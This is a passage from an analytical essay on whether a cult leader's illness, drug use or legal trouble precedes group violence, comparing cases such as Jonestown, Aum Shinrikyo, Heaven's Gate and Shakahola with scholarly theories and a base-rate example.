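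In the forest, Mackenzie taught that followers should fast to death to meet Jesus before the world ended, which he expected in August 2023. He planned for children to die first, then women, then men and finally himself. Armed enforcers strangled or beat people who refused to fast or tried to escape. It is doubtful that Mackenzie meant to starve himself. The committee says that he and the enforcers were eating elaborate meals, and cites menus and cooking equipment found at his house.

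Police arrested Mackenzie again in March 2023, after two children had died, and a court released him on bail of 10,000 shillings, about $75. The committee says he then "intensified the starvation orders". This is the strongest evidence in the case that legal jeopardy led to deaths. Asahara similarly brought forward an attack when he heard the police were coming. But Mackenzie's arrest cannot explain how the deaths began, because the manslaughter charges against him cover fasting from January 2021, more than two years earlier. He was also free for only about three weeks before police arrested him again in April. The committee never managed to question him or the chief government pathologist, who might have been able to say how many people died in those weeks.

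By October 2023 the committee had counted 429 deaths, and the number later passed 450. In October 2026 the High Court in Mombasa convicted Mackenzie of murdering 190 children and one adult, and on 6 November it sentenced him to 200 years in prison. According to allAfrica's *Kenya Cult Leader Paul Mackenzie Sentenced to 200 Years* (2026), half of the sentence was for 183 murders by starvation and half was for eight people killed directly. Another 28 defendants received prison terms.

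On 26 November a second court convicted Mackenzie on all five counts in a terrorism case, along with his wife, Rhoda Mumbua Maweu, and his second-in-command, Smart Deri Mwakalama, according to allAfrica's *Mackenzie, Spouse, Second-in-Command Convicted On All Five Counts in Shakahola Terrorism Case* (2026). The next date in that case is 25 January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Kenyan Cult Leader Convicted of Terrorism* (2026). On 27 November a Mombasa magistrate found him guilty of manslaughter over the deaths of 123 adults. allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) reports that the magistrate also convicted 29 others and acquitted 60. Mackenzie had always denied forcing anyone to starve, but the magistrate found that he gave the instructions to fast to death and decided the order in which people would die. His lawyers are appealing against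 the murder convictions and plan to appeal against the manslaughter verdict.

He also faces charges over deaths that happened while he was in custody. In 2025 searchers found more bodies at Binzaro, another remote place in the same region, and in February 2026 prosecutors charged him over 52 deaths, according to Citizen Digital's *Shakahola cult* (2026). *How Mackenzie Allegedly Directed a Suicide Pact from Behind Bars* (Olage, 2026) reports 29 deaths and an allegation that he organised them from prison with the help of associates. No court has ruled on the allegation. Either he directed the deaths from prison or some of his followers carried on without him, so imprisoning him did not stop the killing.

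### Illness, co-leaders and deputies

Di Mambro's illnesses are better evidence than Applewhite's that a leader's decline can come before the turn to violence, because planning a mass suicide cannot cause cancer. A mistaken belief in illness, like Applewhite's, could either lead to such a plan or result from it. Applewhite had taught for years that the body was something to leave behind, and if he hoped to leave soon, he may have been quick to take his symptoms as a sign that the time had come. Jones's claims to have cancer are weaker evidence still, because he had been making them since his years in Indiana and sometimes faked his attacks. Whether an illness was real probably mattered much less to followers, who could only go by what the leader told them and how he looked.

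A second leader can protect a group if only one of the leaders is in trouble. Applewhite held his group together when Nettles died. In the Solar Temple, Jouret might have done the same for Di Mambro, since he was much younger and had been the order's main public speaker, but by 1994 he had lost his audience and apparently his will to live. The Ugandan movement had several leaders, but all of them had endorsed the same prophecy, and its failure discredited them all.

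A leader's own condition is least useful as a warning sign when deputies can act for him. In 1984 Rajneesh was silent and had a bad back, while his deputy Sheela was running a poisoning campaign. Her legal position and her fear of losing power were at least as relevant as his. At Shakahola the courts put Mackenzie at the centre, but he still needed enforcers to make people starve, and dozens of his followers have also been convicted. Synanon falls between these cases, since Dederich had made threats against lawyers in general and two younger men took the snake to Morantz's house.

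## How could a leader's decline lead followers to kill or die?

In these groups, many people besides the leader carried out the violence or submitted to it. Scholars have suggested several ways his illness or arrest could have led them to do so, and six seem worth taking seriously. These explanations depend on different assumptions. For example, some apply only if followers have begun to doubt the leader, while others require that followers still believe everything he says.

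### Lost proof

In Weber's account, a charismatic leader has to keep proving his gifts. Dawson calls this effort "legitimation work", and Walliss calls its breakdown a crisis. Walliss sorts the crises in these groups into three types: the leader suffers a rebuff or loses his reputation, someone exposes his tricks, or he loses his health.

A leader in decline can make smaller claims or escalate. Thomas Robbins writes in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society that some leaders keep their movement in constant turmoil, so that no stable organisation can form and everyone still seems to need them. They may also pick fights with outsiders, which draws members together. The turmoil tends to drive out the people who are least loyal and least willing to support extreme measures.

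The sociologist Doyle Paul Johnson saw Jones's career as a spiral in which each attempt to protect his authority created new threats to it. In Johnson's view, as Maaga summarises it, an isolated settlement can have this effect. A leader moves his followers to a remote place to keep them away from critics, but then has to spend his time organising food and shelter and has less chance to inspire them.

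Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, thinks that the leaders of the violent groups all mishandled the same four problems: keeping up their image, stopping followers from identifying with them too closely, managing the growth of a settled organisation and finding new successes. When they failed, he argues, their groups stagnated or became unstable, and a sense of desperation spread from the leader to the members. Growth is also risky because it distances a leader from most of his followers, who may then think even more highly of him.

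Asahara's election defeat in 1990, after which Aum began making weapons, fits this mechanism best. But the defeat was a humiliation rather than an illness, and cases in which sickness had this effect are harder to find. Jones's followers took his poor health as a sign of self-sacrifice. According to Maaga, the Temple admired exhaustion in general, and members could see dark circles under the eyes as a mark of loyalty.

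If followers still believe in their leader when the violence begins, losing proof of the leader's powers cannot explain it. Members of Heaven's Gate seem to have kept their faith in this way. Walliss counts Applewhite's failing health as a crisis of authority, but the member called Glnody expressed no doubt about Applewhite's powers in a farewell statement.

### A short horizon

A leader who expects to die soon has little time left to finish his work and little to fear from punishment. This need not endanger his followers if somebody else can take over, but it becomes dangerous if he has taught that only he can save them. They would then expect to lose their salvation when he dies, and he or they may decide that everyone should die together.

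Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, and Robert Robins, a political scientist, studied sick heads of state in *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (Post and Robins, 1993). According to a summary by the bookseller Awesome Books, one of their themes is that a fatal illness can make a leader more determined to leave a mark on history. Robbins sees a particular danger in messianic leaders, who "identify the millennial destiny of humankind with their own personal vicissitudes". Such a leader might take a cancer diagnosis as a sign that the world is about to end.

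Heaven's Gate is the best example, since Applewhite wrongly believed he was dying and had no successor. This explanation requires followers with strong faith, so it fits Heaven's Gate, while the explanation based on lost proof does not. But expecting to die can also make a leader look for a successor, as Jones may have been doing when he gave up control of his bank accounts.

The mechanism fails if the leader meant to survive his followers, as Jones did in his 1973 plan and Mackenzie apparently did at Shakahola. It also matters when the leader learned he was ill. If Di Mambro found out about his cancer only after the Solar Temple began teaching that its members should leave the world, the illness could have hastened the deaths but not inspired them.

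### Drugs

The sociologist Stephen Kent proposes a model in which drugs play a large role. He adapted it from Kenneth Roy's work on violent teenagers, and uses it to look for causes of violence at four levels: in the leader's mind, in his dealings with individuals, within the group, and between the group and outsiders. Kent argues that a leader's personal problems can spread through all four. A paranoid leader, for instance, may teach a paranoid theology and build an organisation that treats critics as enemies. Drugs can worsen his existing problems or weaken his self-control. Bromley and Melton are more doubtful that one person's character can explain a whole organisation's actions.

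Clinical research supports part of this model. Doctors have known since the 1950s that amphetamines can cause psychosis, and early experimenters produced it by injecting people with dextroamphetamine, the drug an associate pastor found in Jones's toiletry bag. Later studies mostly concern methamphetamine, a close relative. *Violent offences of methamphetamine users and dilemmas of forensic psychiatric assessment*, a review, describes a study of 276 dependent users. Their odds of psychotic symptoms were 4 times as high in months when they used the drug on up to 15 days as in months when they abstained, and about 11 times as high in months when they used it on more than 15 days.

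The delusions in methamphetamine psychosis are usually of persecution, which is the kind that matters here. Zarrabi, Khalkhali and colleagues studied 152 patients at a hospital in northern Iran in *Clinical features, course and treatment of methamphetamine-induced psychosis in psychiatric inpatients* (2016). About 86 per cent had delusions of persecution and about 76 per cent had been violent, according to *Antipsychotics for Amphetamine Psychosis*. These patients were ill enough to be in hospital, so the figures are a poor guide to the average user.

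Many methamphetamine users never become psychotic. *A Comparison of Methamphetamine-Induced Psychosis and Schizophrenia* cites a meta-analysis in which 36.5 per cent of users had a psychotic disorder, though individual studies have found rates from 7 to 76 per cent. Healthy volunteers who took the drug in an experiment had only mild symptoms, according to *Effects of Methamphetamine Administration on Information Gathering during Probabilistic Reasoning*.

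Amphetamine psychosis also tends to disappear when the drug leaves the body, so it does not easily explain Jones's last day. The pathologists who examined him reported no amphetamines. The barbiturates they found could have weakened his restraint and judgment, but his fears began before his drug abuse, and he needed many other people, most of them sober, to carry out the deaths.

Intoxication more easily explains violence that a leader commits himself. One of Kent's examples is Roch Thériault, the leader of a small Canadian commune, who performed crude surgery on his followers while drunk and amputated one person's arm. Nobody had to plan these attacks or pass on an order.

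If a leader's drug use were causing the violence, the violence should increase as he uses more and ease when he stops. Dederich first broke Synanon's rule against violence during his long period of sobriety, which is evidence against drugs as the cause in that case. A leader may also start drinking because he has lost power. Robins and Post (1997) write in *Political Paranoia* that Joseph McCarthy, the American senator who led a hunt for communists in the 1950s, drank very heavily after the Senate censured him and the press lost interest, but did not become more paranoid.

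### Lost correction

Robbins argues that charismatic leaders tend to lose the people who would tell them when they are being unreasonable. Because their position is so insecure, these leaders have a reason to get rid of dissenters and possible rivals, and the people who remain mostly praise them. In Walliss's summary of Robbins's argument, a leader who comes to rely on this praise may grow more extreme and paranoid, and the defection of a senior member can be a severe shock. Post (2014), in *Selfobjects*, observes that heads of state with healthy self-esteem, by contrast, want advisers who challenge them.

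Followers may also explain away the leader's strange behaviour. Lifton called this the "deification of idiosyncrasy". When Jones wore dark glasses, for example, members heard that he was shielding them from holy energy. Once followers have learned to find sacred meaning in everything the leader does, signs that his judgment is failing no longer alarm them.

Peoples Temple fits this mechanism best. In the papers Maaga studied, Tish Leroy, the accountant, complained that disagreeing with policy was considered treasonous and that Jones had told people not to criticise him publicly. After a suicide rehearsal in the summer of 1978, Lisa Layton, Deborah Layton Blakey's mother, said she felt deceived. Dick Tropp reported this to Jones and warned him that residents who voted against immediate suicide then faced questions implying that they were cowards or disloyal.

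Maaga uses the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why ordinary residents stayed silent. According to the theory, people avoid facts that conflict with a belief they have committed a great deal to. Most residents had little direct contact with Jones, so they could ignore his drug use and judge Jonestown by the friends they lived and worked with. His aides saw him too often to ignore it.

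The same papers show that some criticism still reached Jones. Maaga thinks he took Tropp's letter seriously, and other leaders apparently read it too. After Jones accused his son Stephan of being afraid to die, Stephan contradicted him at a public meeting. But nobody had the power to make Jones act on these objections. If a group turned violent while its leader's advisers were still independent and outspoken, that would be stronger evidence against the mechanism, because it would suggest that frank advice makes little difference.

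### Concealment

Sometimes violence begins after members commit a crime or hide an accident, which gives the leader reason to fear the police. Anyone who knows about it is now a threat to him. Killing that person creates a worse secret and more accomplices, who have their own reasons to prevent an investigation because they could go to prison too. The leader may no longer need to persuade them that the cause is holy.

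Aum is the clearest case. The group hid Majima's death, then murdered Taguchi and later Sakamoto. The violence began inside the group, though someone who looked only at Sakamoto's murder might conclude that outside pressure had started it.

If a leader has people killed to conceal something damaging, the victims should be people who know about it and have not yet told anyone. The murder of Antonio Dutoit in the Solar Temple fits this explanation poorly because, according to a member's letter to Di Mambro, Dutoit had already been talking about the faked miracles for years. There was little left to hide, so revenge is a better explanation. Kent compares attacks on defectors to stalking by abusive partners after a breakup, because in both cases someone cannot bear to lose power over another person.

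This mechanism also explains murder better than suicide. After the gunmen killed Congressman Ryan, people at Jonestown could expect arrests, and some may have preferred to die. But the plan for mass suicide existed long before the shooting.

### The inner circle

A leader's aides can have as much to lose from his decline as he does. Their power comes from him, so they may hide his condition, speak for him and eventually make decisions in his name. According to the Schweitzer Online summary of Post and Robins's book, this is a danger in closed societies with no clear rules for succession. The ailing ruler and his advisers, "a captive king and his captive court", depend on each other for survival.

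Hiding a leader's illness is common and seldom leads to killing. WBEZ's *What Happens When Political Leaders Get Sick?* lists Woodrow Wilson, Winston Churchill and François Mitterrand among the democratic politicians who concealed an illness. Concealment can explain violence only if the aides also use the leader's authority to order or organise it.

There is good evidence that aides at Jonestown helped hide Jones's condition. Maaga believes that Carolyn Layton and Karen Layton, among others, helped him get and take drugs. Both women's passports showed frequent trips to Venezuela, and a private investigator said that Karen's were mainly to buy drugs for the clinic. Talk of low blood sugar may have been the leadership's way of explaining his drowsiness and slurred speech. Maaga wonders whether the Temple chose Guyana partly because drugs would be easier to get there, but admits she has no concrete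 evidence.

Rajneeshpuram is the better example of a deputy acting in the leader's name, but Rajneesh chose to be silent and may have known about Sheela's plots. Neither case clearly shows aides both hiding a leader's incapacity and ordering violence without him.

An article from the Hoover Institution argues that a ruler's backers stay loyal only while they expect him to keep giving them money and power, and that they begin courting a likely successor once they know he is dying. Some people at Jonestown were thinking about succession. Grace Stoen believed that the aide Mike Prokes stayed because he expected Jones to die soon and wanted to help run the settlement properly afterwards. In a written exercise, one resident suggested Marceline as an eventual leader but was not sure people would follow a woman. Aides who expected a good future under someone else had less reason to die with Jones.

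Evidence that the leader gave the decisive orders himself also counts against this mechanism, and there is such evidence for both Asahara and Jones.

### How a leader's fears spread

In several of these mechanisms, followers come to share the leader's belief that enemies are closing in. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter describes such a group as a social system in which trusted members watch the others and report back, so the leader hears about doubts early and can suppress them. He argues that a leader who thinks he is uniquely important wants complete control, and that this makes him more suspicious. The leader then creates a siege mentality to protect the group from its supposed enemies, which seems to justify even tighter control.

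Robins and Post explain why sensible people might go along with a leader's exaggerated fears. Leaders usually have some real rivals, so even an exaggerated fear has some basis. Presentation also matters. One of them saw two men handing out leaflets on opposite street corners in Washington. The first warned that the government was controlling people's minds through silent radios in their dental fillings, and passers-by avoided him. The second was promoting the conspiracy theories of Lyndon LaRouche, an American political activist, with a leaflet that also described mass brainwashing by a hidden elite. Robins and Post find LaRouche's ideas just as bizarre, but LaRouche did not seem mentally ill, could build an organisation and offered plenty of apparent evidence.

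Even so, LaRouche's movement remained marginal. Robins and Post think this was because it did not attach itself to conflicts over race, religion or money. If they are right, a leader's persecutory beliefs will spread most easily among people who already have grievances. Many members of Peoples Temple were black Americans who had lived through segregation and already knew, without Jones telling them, that the authorities could be hostile.

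A suspicious leader can also create the enemies he imagines, as when Koresh's weapon purchases attracted federal agents. Followers who knew only that the agents had come would have had good reason to think he had been right.

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, or madness shared by two, in which one person takes on another's delusion. They thought it required a dominant person and a more passive one who had lived closely together for a long time, cut off from other people. The delusion also had to be plausible enough to appeal to hopes or fears they shared. All of these conditions could exist in an isolated commune with a powerful leader.

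The comparison with shared delusion has limits. Most recorded cases involve two people or a single family, and psychiatrists generally do not call a belief a delusion if others in a person's culture or subculture accept it. Hundreds of followers who share a doctrine come close to being such a subculture. In the classic cases, the second person's belief often fades once the two are separated, whereas some believers in Heaven's Gate kept their faith after Applewhite died.

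A leader can also spread fears he does not have. Franken and Goodfriend (2026) suggest that psychopathy, a lasting pattern of manipulation and lack of remorse, helps explain Jones's behavior. He certainly staged attacks on himself. Followers who believed these attacks were real drew a reasonable conclusion from false evidence, and did not need to share any delusion. A healthy, calculating leader could therefore produce the same siege mentality as a paranoid one, so a group's siege mentality alone does not show that its leader is in decline.

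### How the mechanisms combine

Wessinger's concept of the fragile millennial group helps show how these mechanisms could work together. Such a group's highest goal, which might be reaching heaven or building a perfect society, is under threat from inside and outside at once. In Walliss's account of the model, outside opposition usually makes the internal problems worse. Members may then attack the people they blame or try to reach the goal through death.

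A leader's decline can threaten the group's goal. If he loses credibility, members may doubt that they will ever achieve it. If he is dying, they may run out of time. If he has committed crimes, the police may break up the group. When critics have left and aides are hiding the truth, members may not know how serious the danger is and may overestimate it.

At Jonestown most of these mechanisms were at work at once, while courts and relatives were trying to remove children from the community. Dawson calls the outside threat real but relatively minor, and thinks the group's instability magnified it. In Aum the mechanisms came one after another. Concealment led to the first murders, a public humiliation was followed by the weapons programme, and the fear of a police raid set off the attack on the underground.

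The mechanisms can also work against one another. A leader who loses credibility may lose many of his followers, which leaves fewer people to kill or die for him. The Solar Temple lost many members this way before 1994, although those who stayed may have been the most committed.

Dawson thinks the crucial moment is when a group changes its teaching to allow killing or suicide. After that, he argues, what the authorities do matters much less. In Peoples Temple, he thinks this moment came when the suicide rehearsals began, and in Heaven's Gate when Applewhite gave up his teaching against suicide. If Dawson is right, a leader's decline before the change could help cause it, while a later decline can affect only when and how people die. Jones's worst decline came several years after he first talked of mass suicide.

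Scholars disagree about how much outside pressure is necessary for a group to turn violent. Dawson once favoured the view that violence grows out of escalating conflict between a group and its opponents. Studying terrorism led him to take more seriously the idea that apocalyptic belief and charismatic authority can be enough to cause it. He points out that the Solar Temple, Aum and Heaven's Gate faced little effective opposition, although their leaders and many of their members felt persecuted and short of time.

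### Why most crises pass without violence

Dawson identifies three internal conditions for this kind of violence: strong apocalyptic beliefs, heavy investment in a charismatic leader, and isolation from the rest of society. He considers the first two necessary but not sufficient. Many groups with a failing leader lack at least one of the three. Members who expect no imminent end of the world have less reason to treat the leader's illness as a cosmic emergency, and members with jobs and friends elsewhere can leave.

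Believers are also good at explaining bad news. Walliss notes that they may treat a failed prophecy as a test of faith, decide that their prayers have delayed the disaster, or even conclude that the event took place in a spiritual form that nobody could see. A leader who can offer such an explanation in time does not need to escalate.

Some leaders let their authority shrink. As a movement grows, its staff tend to want regular procedures and a larger say. Robbins notes that a leader may ignore, support or fight this. Fighting it carries the greatest risk of instability. If he supports it, the group gradually acquires the rules and offices that let an ordinary organisation survive a director's illness.

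Other loyalties can protect members too. The sociologist Edgar Mills argued that groups with long traditions have competing values that discourage blind obedience. Maaga doubts that this explains much at Jonestown, where most members from the Temple's early, more traditional years also died. But two families from those years, the Parks and the Bogues, chose to leave with Congressman Ryan, and she thinks their commitment to one another probably helped them leave.

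Dawson suggests, based on research on terrorism, that a realistic alternative can stop people from becoming more extreme, and he thinks the same is true of religious groups. For a group with a failing leader, the alternative might be a successor members trust or a way to leave without disgrace.

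## How strong is the evidence that decline causes violence?

The evidence supports the claim that a leader's decline sometimes affected when a group acted, but it is too weak to show how much more dangerous a group becomes when its leader falls ill or faces arrest. Scholars chose most of these cases because they ended in death. Most groups get through a leader's crisis without killing anyone, so finding decline among the leaders of violent groups doesn't show that it caused the violence. In several cases, the violence caused the leader's troubles, or something else caused both.

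### Which came first?

The table lists the earliest known dates for each leader's decline and for the group's violence or preparations for violence, including talk of mass suicide. It leaves out failed prophecies and exposed tricks, which are not forms of decline.

| Group and leader | Decline and when it first appears | First violence or preparation | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple (Jones) | Fears of persecution, 1961; drug abuse, about 1970; custody order, 1977; obvious ill health, late 1977 | First talk of mass suicide, 1973 | Fears and drugs; the custody order and ill health came later |
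| Aum Shinrikyo (Asahara) | Conviction over medicines, 1982; talk of conspiracies, about 1987; looks ill, 1994 | Beatings, 1988; first murder, February 1989 | Conviction and some suspicion; illness came later |
| Branch Davidians (Koresh) | Prosecution over the 1987 gunfight; alarm at a police exercise, March 1992; wounds, February 1993 | Gunfight with a rival, 1987; large-scale arming, early 1992 | The gunfight; alarm and arming came at about the same time |
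| Solar Temple (Di Mambro and Jouret) | Jouret's arrest, 1993; Di Mambro's illnesses, undated | Attempt to buy a gun with a silencer, 1993; murders, September 1994 | Unclear, since the arrest was over the gun |
| Heaven's Gate (Applewhite) | Failing health and a mistaken belief in cancer, 1990s | Suicides, March 1997 | Decline, but the belief that bodies were disposable is older |
| Ugandan movement (Mwerinde and Kibwetere) | None confirmed | Disappearance of dissenters, apparently early 2000 | Impossible to say |
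| Synanon (Dederich) | Starts drinking again, 1978 | Dederich breaks the rule on violence, 1973; beating of a rancher, 1975 | Violence |
| Rajneeshpuram (Rajneesh) | Bad back, diabetes and asthma, undated | Poisonings under his deputy, August 1984 | Probably ill health |
| Shakahola (Mackenzie) | Police raid and charges, 2017 | Deaths from fasting, from January 2021 | Legal jeopardy |

Some form of decline came before the violence in at least four of the nine groups, and probably in Rajneeshpuram too. But this test is easy to pass because it allows four forms of decline and sets no time limit. Asahara's conviction came six years before the first beatings, and Jones's fears dated from twelve years before he first spoke of mass suicide. Many people who lead a controversial group for decades will at some point be ill, frightened or in court.

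A stricter test would require the leader's condition to have worsened in the two years before the group first committed or prepared for violence. The Solar Temple's murders came about a year after Jouret's arrest, but he was already trying to get a weapon when the police caught him. At Shakahola, the earliest deaths listed in the charges came about two years after Mackenzie's 2019 arrest. Heaven's Gate might pass, but it is unclear when in the 1990s the group decided on suicide. The two-year limit is arbitrary, and a different one would change the results.

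The strength of the evidence also depends on which event needs explaining. At Jonestown, all four forms of decline came before the deaths, but only Jones's fears and drug abuse came before the idea of mass suicide.

### Leaders whose groups did not kill

These groups are well known because they ended in violence. To find out whether a leader's decline makes violence more likely, a researcher would also need to know how often leaders decline in groups that stay peaceful. The United States has more than 2,000 religious groups, but according to an encyclopedia entry on violence and *New Religious Movements*, fewer than two dozen have been involved in homicides or suicides with multiple deaths since the 1970s. The entry does not include the number of other groups that had a sick, addicted or frightened leader.

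Many peaceful failures leave no record. Dawson notes that hundreds of new religions appear in North America every few years and that only a small fraction last long enough for anyone to notice. If a leader with thirty followers became ill and the followers drifted away, scholars would probably never hear of it.

Several well-known leaders declined without a mass killing. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, reportedly abused alcohol and drugs, and Stephen Kent reads him as paranoid and narcissistic. His organisation also had serious legal trouble. *Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012), a master's thesis by two US Air Force officers, reports that the FBI raided Scientology's Washington church in 1977 and took 48,000 documents. Eleven officials, including Hubbard's wife, faced charges.

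Scientology was hostile to its critics. A policy Hubbard wrote in 1967 allowed members to trick, sue or injure people the organisation had declared enemies, and a year later he withdrew the policy's name because it was bad for public relations. But Scientology did not teach that the world was about to end. Hubbard had given up his administrative posts in 1966, and the movement relied on his writings and a large staff, so his followers had less reason than Applewhite's to think that everything would end with him.

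David Berg, who led the Children of God, stayed in charge through periods of alcoholism. Sun Myung Moon of the Unification Church went to an American prison in 1984 for tax offences. His son Hyo Jin, whom members expected to succeed him, became addicted to cocaine and was violent towards his wife. Moon's church did not turn to mass killing despite these problems.

Elizabeth Clare Prophet's Church Universal and Triumphant is a closer match for the violent groups because it was armed. Szimhart (2013), in a review of the book *Violence and New Religious Movements*, cites court testimony and eyewitnesses who said the church had a truckload of weapons in bunkers in Idaho as early as 1973. About fifteen years later it stockpiled more in Montana, some bought illegally. This resembles Koresh's arming in 1992, but the church had no comparable gun battle. Prophet gave up the leadership because of Alzheimer's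 disease only in the late 1990s, so her illness did not coincide with the church's most heavily armed period.

Frederick Lenz, an American guru known as Zen Master Rama, is an intermediate case. He took LSD and gave it to students, and by Kent's account he became increasingly paranoid. In 1998 he persuaded a follower who was also his lover to take an overdose with him. He died and she survived. His decline apparently led to a death pact, but one between two people rather than the whole group.

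These leaders' cases confirm that decline alone is not enough to cause mass killing, but they don't show that decline is harmless. The cases are few, famous and as hand-picked as the violent ones, so nobody can use them to work out how often decline leads to violence. Some of these leaders' groups also did serious harm. Kent links Berg's childhood experiences to policies that encouraged sexual and physical assaults on women and children in the Children of God.

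### Why a common sign can be a poor predictor

An example with invented figures shows why the peaceful groups matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 groups turn violent. Nine of those 10 have a leader in decline, and so do 198 of the 990 peaceful groups.

| Invented figures | Leader in decline | Leader not in decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Peaceful | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

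Decline is 4.5 times as common in violent groups as in non-violent ones, at 90 per cent against 20 per cent. But only 9 of the 207 groups with a declining leader turn violent, or about 4 per cent. The other 198 are false alarms. Someone who studied only the violent groups would see decline in nine cases out of ten and might easily mistake it for a reliable warning.

A leader's decline still helps predict violence in this example. The risk is 1 in 793, or about 0.13 per cent, for a group whose leader is not in decline, and more than 30 times as high for a group whose leader is. That difference could justify keeping in touch with a group, but hardly raiding it. It also would not prove that decline caused the violence, since isolation or a shortage of money could cause both.

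The result depends heavily on the assumption that 20 per cent of peaceful groups have declining leaders. If 60 per cent did, the chance that a group with a declining leader turns violent would fall to 9 in 603, or 1.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would be 1 per cent, the same as for all groups, so a leader's decline would not help predict violence. The assumption that 10 groups in 1,000 turn violent is more realistic, because it is close to the encyclopedia entry's figures for the United States.

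### Diagnosis after the fact

Evidence about these leaders' minds is mostly second-hand. Jones is a partial exception. A psychiatric examination several years before the deaths found him "paranoid with delusions of grandeur", according to a passage in Reiterman and Jacobs's biography that Kent cites. This gives some clinical support to the view that he was already suspicious and grandiose, but a single examination cannot show whether he was getting worse. Psychiatrists examined Asahara only after his arrest, and the outside experts the FBI consulted on Koresh judged him from a distance.

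Opinions about a leader's mental health can differ widely, as they do for Hubbard. Writers have called him an antisocial personality and a manic depressive with paranoid tendencies. In 1984 a California judge described his organisation, Scientology, as schizophrenic and paranoid and thought it reflected its founder. Kent agrees that Scientology reflected Hubbard's character but thinks schizophrenia was almost certainly the wrong diagnosis.

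Knowing how a group ended can also influence how people describe what came before. When Taylor and Struve graded leaders, they gave Jones, Koresh and Asahara the highest score partly because the men's growing paranoia "eventually led to their demise". If a group's violent end raises its leader's paranoia score, that score cannot be evidence that paranoia caused the violence. Former members have the same problem when they try to identify when a leader changed.

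Many diagnoses of leaders describe a lasting character rather than a decline. Oakes argues in *Prophetic Charisma* that cult leaders typically have narcissistic personalities. If he is right, narcissism may help explain why such people start movements, but it cannot explain why one group turned violent in a particular year while most others never did.

Physical illness is easier to check, though a leader's own account of it may be wrong. Applewhite mistakenly believed he had cancer, and that belief could have affected his decisions. Historians therefore sometimes need to know what illness a leader believed he had, but there is usually less evidence of the belief than of the illness itself.

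### Reverse causation and shared causes

Violence is more likely to lead to legal jeopardy than to any other form of decline, because police investigate groups they suspect of crimes. A study that only counted cases of legal jeopardy among violent groups would find many even if prosecutions never provoked violence.

Violence, or planning it, can also lead to paranoia and drug use. Asahara's suspicions grew once he had murders to hide, and a leader who is planning mass suicide may sleep badly or drink more. Decline and violence can then make each other worse, so even if violence came first, decline may still have contributed to later violence.

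Cancer is better evidence because violence does not cause it, but the two clear examples among these leaders conflict. Heaven's Gate stayed peaceful after Nettles's death, while the Solar Temple turned to murder and suicide under Di Mambro. It is hard to learn much from two cases, especially since nobody has dated Di Mambro's illnesses precisely.

The Solar Temple also had many other problems at the time. Its tricks had been exposed, members had defected and Jouret had been convicted. *New Religious Movements* reports that Di Mambro and Jouret had also fallen out and that recruitment had collapsed. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) adds that the group was close to bankruptcy and that a public utility was investigating infiltration by the order's members. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether Di Mambro's illness was decisive or made no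 difference.

One cause could sometimes produce both the decline and the violence. The move to Guyana separated members of Peoples Temple from relatives and friends who might have helped them leave. It may also have made drugs easier for Jones to get and taken him away from people who would have noticed his condition. His drug use and the danger to his followers would then have increased together, even if the drugs had no effect on his decisions.

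Despite these problems, decline may have been one of several necessary causes. If so, the Solar Temple would have survived its debts and defections under a healthy Di Mambro. Testing this would require finding groups with similar debts, defections and beliefs but healthy leaders.

### The dispute over leaders and opponents

Scholars disagree about whether to look for the cause of violence in the leader. In *Cults, Religion, and Violence*, Bromley and Melton look for it in the relationship between a group and its opponents. Kent objects that they play down the influence of a leader's personality.

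Part of this dispute comes from different definitions of violence. Bromley and Melton explain multiple homicides and suicides, which they find in about twenty newer religions in the late twentieth century. Kent includes beatings, sexual assault, medical neglect and emotional abuse, and considers the number of groups involved too large to count. A leader can inflict many of these harms personally or make them daily policy, so Kent's evidence is stronger for abuse than for mass killing. Both accounts could therefore be right, Kent's about abuse and Bromley and Melton's about mass deaths.

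Kent does not always blame the leader. He writes that the paranoia at Rajneeshpuram was a response to growing challenges from Oregon officials, and not necessarily a direct result of Rajneesh's narcissism. He thinks it is alarmist to exaggerate the role of leaders' disorders but very unwise to ignore it.

*Psychopathologies and the attribution of charisma* (Dawson, 2006) critically examines psychological explanations of this violence. Dawson thinks a leader's derangement cannot explain why anyone followed, but he calls the influence of charismatic leaders one of the constants of these incidents. He has suggested that scholars resisted explanations based on factors inside the groups partly because they did not want to sound like anti-cult campaigners, who simply blamed the leaders. That concern is a reason for scholars to present their findings carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the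 explanations are true.

The sociologist John Hall and his colleagues emphasise outside opposition. In their account, summarised in *New Religious Movements*, an apocalyptic group under pressure may end up at war with its opponents or try to escape them through collective suicide. Bromley describes a conflict that can grow from latent tension to open conflict and then to intensified conflict. At each stage either side can fight, compromise or withdraw, and most conflicts end before the third. If a conflict reaches the third stage, each side comes to see the other as dangerous, people who might have mediated are pushed out, and one side may decide that they cannot both continue to exist.

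This fits Waco well, but as a general explanation outside opposition has the same weakness as leader decline, because it is also common among peaceful groups. Many new religions have faced abductions of members, armed attacks or provocative police action, and *New Religious Movements* reports that virtually all of them responded by going to court. Galanter's model also includes government mismanagement, but he means that officials did too little to stop illegal activity. Hall's evidence would lead a government to worry about overreacting, and Galanter's about waiting too long.

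Walliss replies to Hall and Bromley that outside opposition is neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. His examples are Heaven's Gate and the Ugandan movement, though he accepts that opposition may have played some part in both. Even if opponents did not cause all of this violence, it does not follow that the leader's condition did.

Walliss's explanation for the other groups also allows opposition to be "real or perceived", which makes Hall's and Kent's theories harder to tell apart. A paranoid leader can convince followers that they are under attack when they aren't. Hall could count this as opposition, since the group is responding to enemies it believes in, and Kent could attribute it to the leader's disorder. Asahara's claims about gas attacks could support either theory.

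Scholars agree more about particular cases than about general models. According to *New Religious Movements*, they are most likely to attribute the violence at Waco to outside provocation and the deaths in Heaven's Gate to the group's own dynamics, with the Solar Temple in between. If they are right, leader decline probably mattered in some of these groups and hardly at all in others, so an average effect across all of them would not describe any of them very well.

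### Scoring 52 movements

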